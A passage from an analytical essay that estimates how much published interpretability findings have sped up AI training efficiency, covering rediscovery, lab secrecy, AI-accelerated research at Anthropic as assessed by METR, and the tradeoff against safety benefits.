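Neither of the two large changes came from an interpretability finding. The transformer's designers wanted better translation and faster training on parallel hardware. The second change came from DeepMind researchers, who trained many models of different sizes and found that developers had been training on too little text for the size of their models.

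That leaves the 2.6-fold gain from other changes, plus a 6.5-fold gap between this total and Ho and colleagues' 22,000. Multiplied together, these make a factor of about 17, or 28% of the 22,000-fold gain on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the 6.5-fold gap could come from better data or tokenisation, errors in their extrapolation, or many small innovations they didn't test. Any contribution interpretability made to training efficiency up to 2023 has to fit within the 28%, along with those of data selection, optimisers and everything else.

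The speedrun offers a rough way to divide the 28%, because it consists mostly of small changes like these. Findings about model internals accounted for 1.2% to 13% of its gains from January 2025 to October 2026, before Brunborg's record. Applied to the 28%, those shares would be 0.3% to 3.7% of all progress in training efficiency, or one to 13 days per year. Applied to all efficiency progress, they would give four to 47 days, but this assumes that interpretability matters as much to changes like the transformer as to small adjustments.

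Rediscovery limits the total time gained from interpretability. If interpretability adds 13 days each year and other people would have found each improvement after a year on average, each year's gains roughly replace the previous year's, and the field stays about 13 days ahead.

One commenter in 2023 guessed that publishing norms like those Hobbhahn and Chan discussed could change the speed of capability progress by around 10%, or 36 days a year. To have had that effect, published interpretability findings would need to have produced more than two universally adopted 5% gains a year, all of which nobody else would have found, and the known cases fall far short of that.

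The calculation has serious weaknesses. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from tiny models to ones trained with vastly more compute, although the two large changes kept their majority share when they varied a key parameter by 25%. Their study stops in 2023, before most models with learned sinks, gates or recurrent layers were released. It also measures only training efficiency, so it leaves out the savings from many of the best-documented uses of internal findings, including 8-bit compression and StreamingLLM, which make finished models cheaper to run. Those savings can still speed up progress, since developers can spend them on experiments.

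Scale could also make a future finding far more valuable than any known one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes improvements that add the same capability at every level of computing power from improvements that add more as computing power grows. The speedrun can't identify the second kind, because every run is small. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms bring no benefit until a developer has enough computing power to use them. If an interpretability insight led to an architecture like that, the largest companies would gain most from its publication.

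### Why the public record could be wrong

Some of the errors make spillover look too small. Closed laboratories disclose almost nothing about their architectures, and a review process like Anthropic's would hold back the findings most useful to engineers. Anthropic has withheld information because it could help other developers. It let METR study how far AI is speeding up its research, then redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Nothing public shows whether any of that information concerns interpretability.

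Rare successes are a bigger problem for the estimate than secrecy. Hobbhahn and Chan warned that a few publishing decisions will account for most of the impact, so five harmless publications are weak evidence that a sixth will be harmless. Their example was superposition, the idea that networks store more features than they have neurons. They thought a breakthrough in understanding it might lead to architectures that need a tenth as much compute.

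If efficiency triples every year, a tenfold gain is worth 2.1 years of progress, so a 2% chance of one is worth about as much as a certain gain of 5%. Such a small chance would also be very hard to detect from experience. If researchers had published 100 comparable findings and none had produced a tenfold gain, the true chance per finding could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At 3%, each finding would be worth an average of 23 days of progress, more than the upper estimate for a whole year of ordinary findings. There is no particular reason to think the chance is that high, and researchers would probably compete intensely to find a tenfold gain. But the history would not clearly rule out either an estimate of 3% or one of 0.01%.

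Interpretability may also influence engineers in ways they never record. One of the 2023 commenters argued that Olah's articles are widely used in machine learning courses, and offered to bet that if someone surveyed leading engineers, at least one of the articles would appear in a top-ten reading list. Another was willing to take the other side of the bet, expecting the list to cover practical matters such as debugging and using software libraries. Nobody seems to have run the survey. Even if the articles made the list, it would be hard to know how much they had sped up engineers' work.

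Other errors make spillover look too large, because published accounts include motives added afterwards and omit most failures. Treating each stated motive as the whole cause of an improvement, as in the upper speedrun figure, almost certainly overstates interpretability's contribution.

For ordinary findings, these errors probably don't make the estimate more than a few times too high or too low. Too many teams found the same improvements without interpretability for it to have been a large hidden cause of them. For rare insights, the estimate is almost entirely a matter of judgement because there are few cases and secrecy hides evidence.

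### When AI systems run the research

The estimates so far assume that people do most of the research, which is becoming less true. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) reported this as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly, but much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work could differ. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

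Faster research shrinks the effect of an ordinary interpretability finding in two ways. If efficiency grows ninefold per year instead of threefold, twice the pace on a logarithmic scale, a 5% gain is worth eight days of progress instead of 16. Other researchers, human or AI, should also find the same improvement sooner. If the average wait falls from a year to six months, that smaller lead also lasts half as long.

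Agents may shorten the wait further because they can try far more variants than people can, as in the speedrun. Small components such as shifted keys are easy to code and quick to test, so a broad enough search would probably find most of them.

Whether cheap experiments can replace insight depends on what limits the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats research labour and computing for experiments as separate inputs of similar importance. In her simple model, progress in algorithms depends on the square root of the product of labour and experiment computing, so doubling its pace with the same computing takes four times the labour. Algorithms are only part of overall progress, and good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore estimates, very roughly, that AI must make Anthropic's researchers about ten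 times as productive to double the pace of overall progress.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a similar formula, in which progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × experiment computing^0.45.

He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. Counting that extra computing power separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. But he observes that neither input is much use without the other, since researchers can't tell which ideas work without running experiments.

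If labour becomes abundant while computing for experiments stays scarce, good reasons for choosing one experiment over another become more valuable. In Tadepalli's formula, a finding that halved the computing needed to test for improvements would raise the pace by 37%, as much as doubling the computing budget would. No known interpretability finding has come close to that. But the small recall tests that designers derived partly from induction heads save a modest amount of computing by ruling out weak architectures before anyone trains them at scale. In 2023 a forum commenter relayed a similar argument, that engineers might turn to interpretability for ideas once models became too expensive for trial and error.

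Outsiders can't check which input is scarcer at Anthropic. METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic had the analysis of possible bottlenecks redacted. METR's estimate also covers AI assistance as a whole, so it doesn't show how often the assistants rely on looking inside a model rather than trying many variants.

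AI systems could produce more interpretability findings. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations of the neurons in GPT-2, and Anthropic's natural language autoencoders now describe activations in words. If agents ran such analyses routinely during training, they might detect layers that contribute little or tokens that cause problems, which engineers would miss. Agents can also read far more research than any engineer, so they might try old findings that nobody has used. These developments are plausible, but the public examples of automated interpretability are mainly for safety and auditing.

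Automated analysis could make internal findings more important to capabilities and published interpretability research less so. Engineers working on compression usually did their own analysis because they needed it to solve a problem. Agents would make this easier for every company, which would then have less need to wait for outside researchers to publish.

Faster research also weakens the assumption that a lead disappears when someone else finds the same change. Suppose a company's research pace doubles over a year purely because its models are improving, with the pace rising in step with their capability. If the company has a 5% gain throughout that year, slightly better models do its research, and in this simplified case the extra research adds roughly another 5% by the end of the year. The company keeps this second gain, worth about eight days at the new pace, even after everyone else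 has found the first. The lasting gain would be smaller if AI caused only part of the acceleration, as both METR and Tadepalli believe. Even so, early gains matter more once AI speeds up its own development, which partly offsets the effect of faster rediscovery.

### Spillover against safety

A capability gain doesn't by itself show that publishing a finding was a mistake. Hobbhahn and Chan thought that as interpretability became more useful for safety, it would probably become more useful for capabilities too. They also considered that models made more efficient through better understanding might be easier to interpret than models improved by trial and error, although engineers could soon modify them in ways that removed this advantage. Nanda expected successful interpretability work to help both safety and capabilities, and thought it far better on balance than most capabilities work.

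Nobody in the dispute measured the safety benefit in units that allowed a direct comparison. A commenter who writes as 1a3orn came closest, by describing a tradeoff they would accept. They preferred a future in which capabilities were six months further ahead after five years, but everyone could easily look inside their models and did so, to one with neither the tools nor the acceleration. 1a3orn argued that interpretability tools improve through use, and that secrecy would prevent thousands of people from testing and refining them.

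If efficiency triples every year, six months of progress is a gain of 73%, equivalent to about 11 separate gains of 5% that everyone adopts and nobody else would have found. At the upper estimate of 13 days a year, ordinary interpretability findings would bring capabilities forward by 67 days over five years if nobody else would have made them, and by about 13 days if others would have made them a year later on average. Either way, the spillover so far is much smaller than 1a3orn was willing to accept. But most developers still can't easily look inside their models and understand what they find, so the tools that were supposed to justify it have not arrived either.
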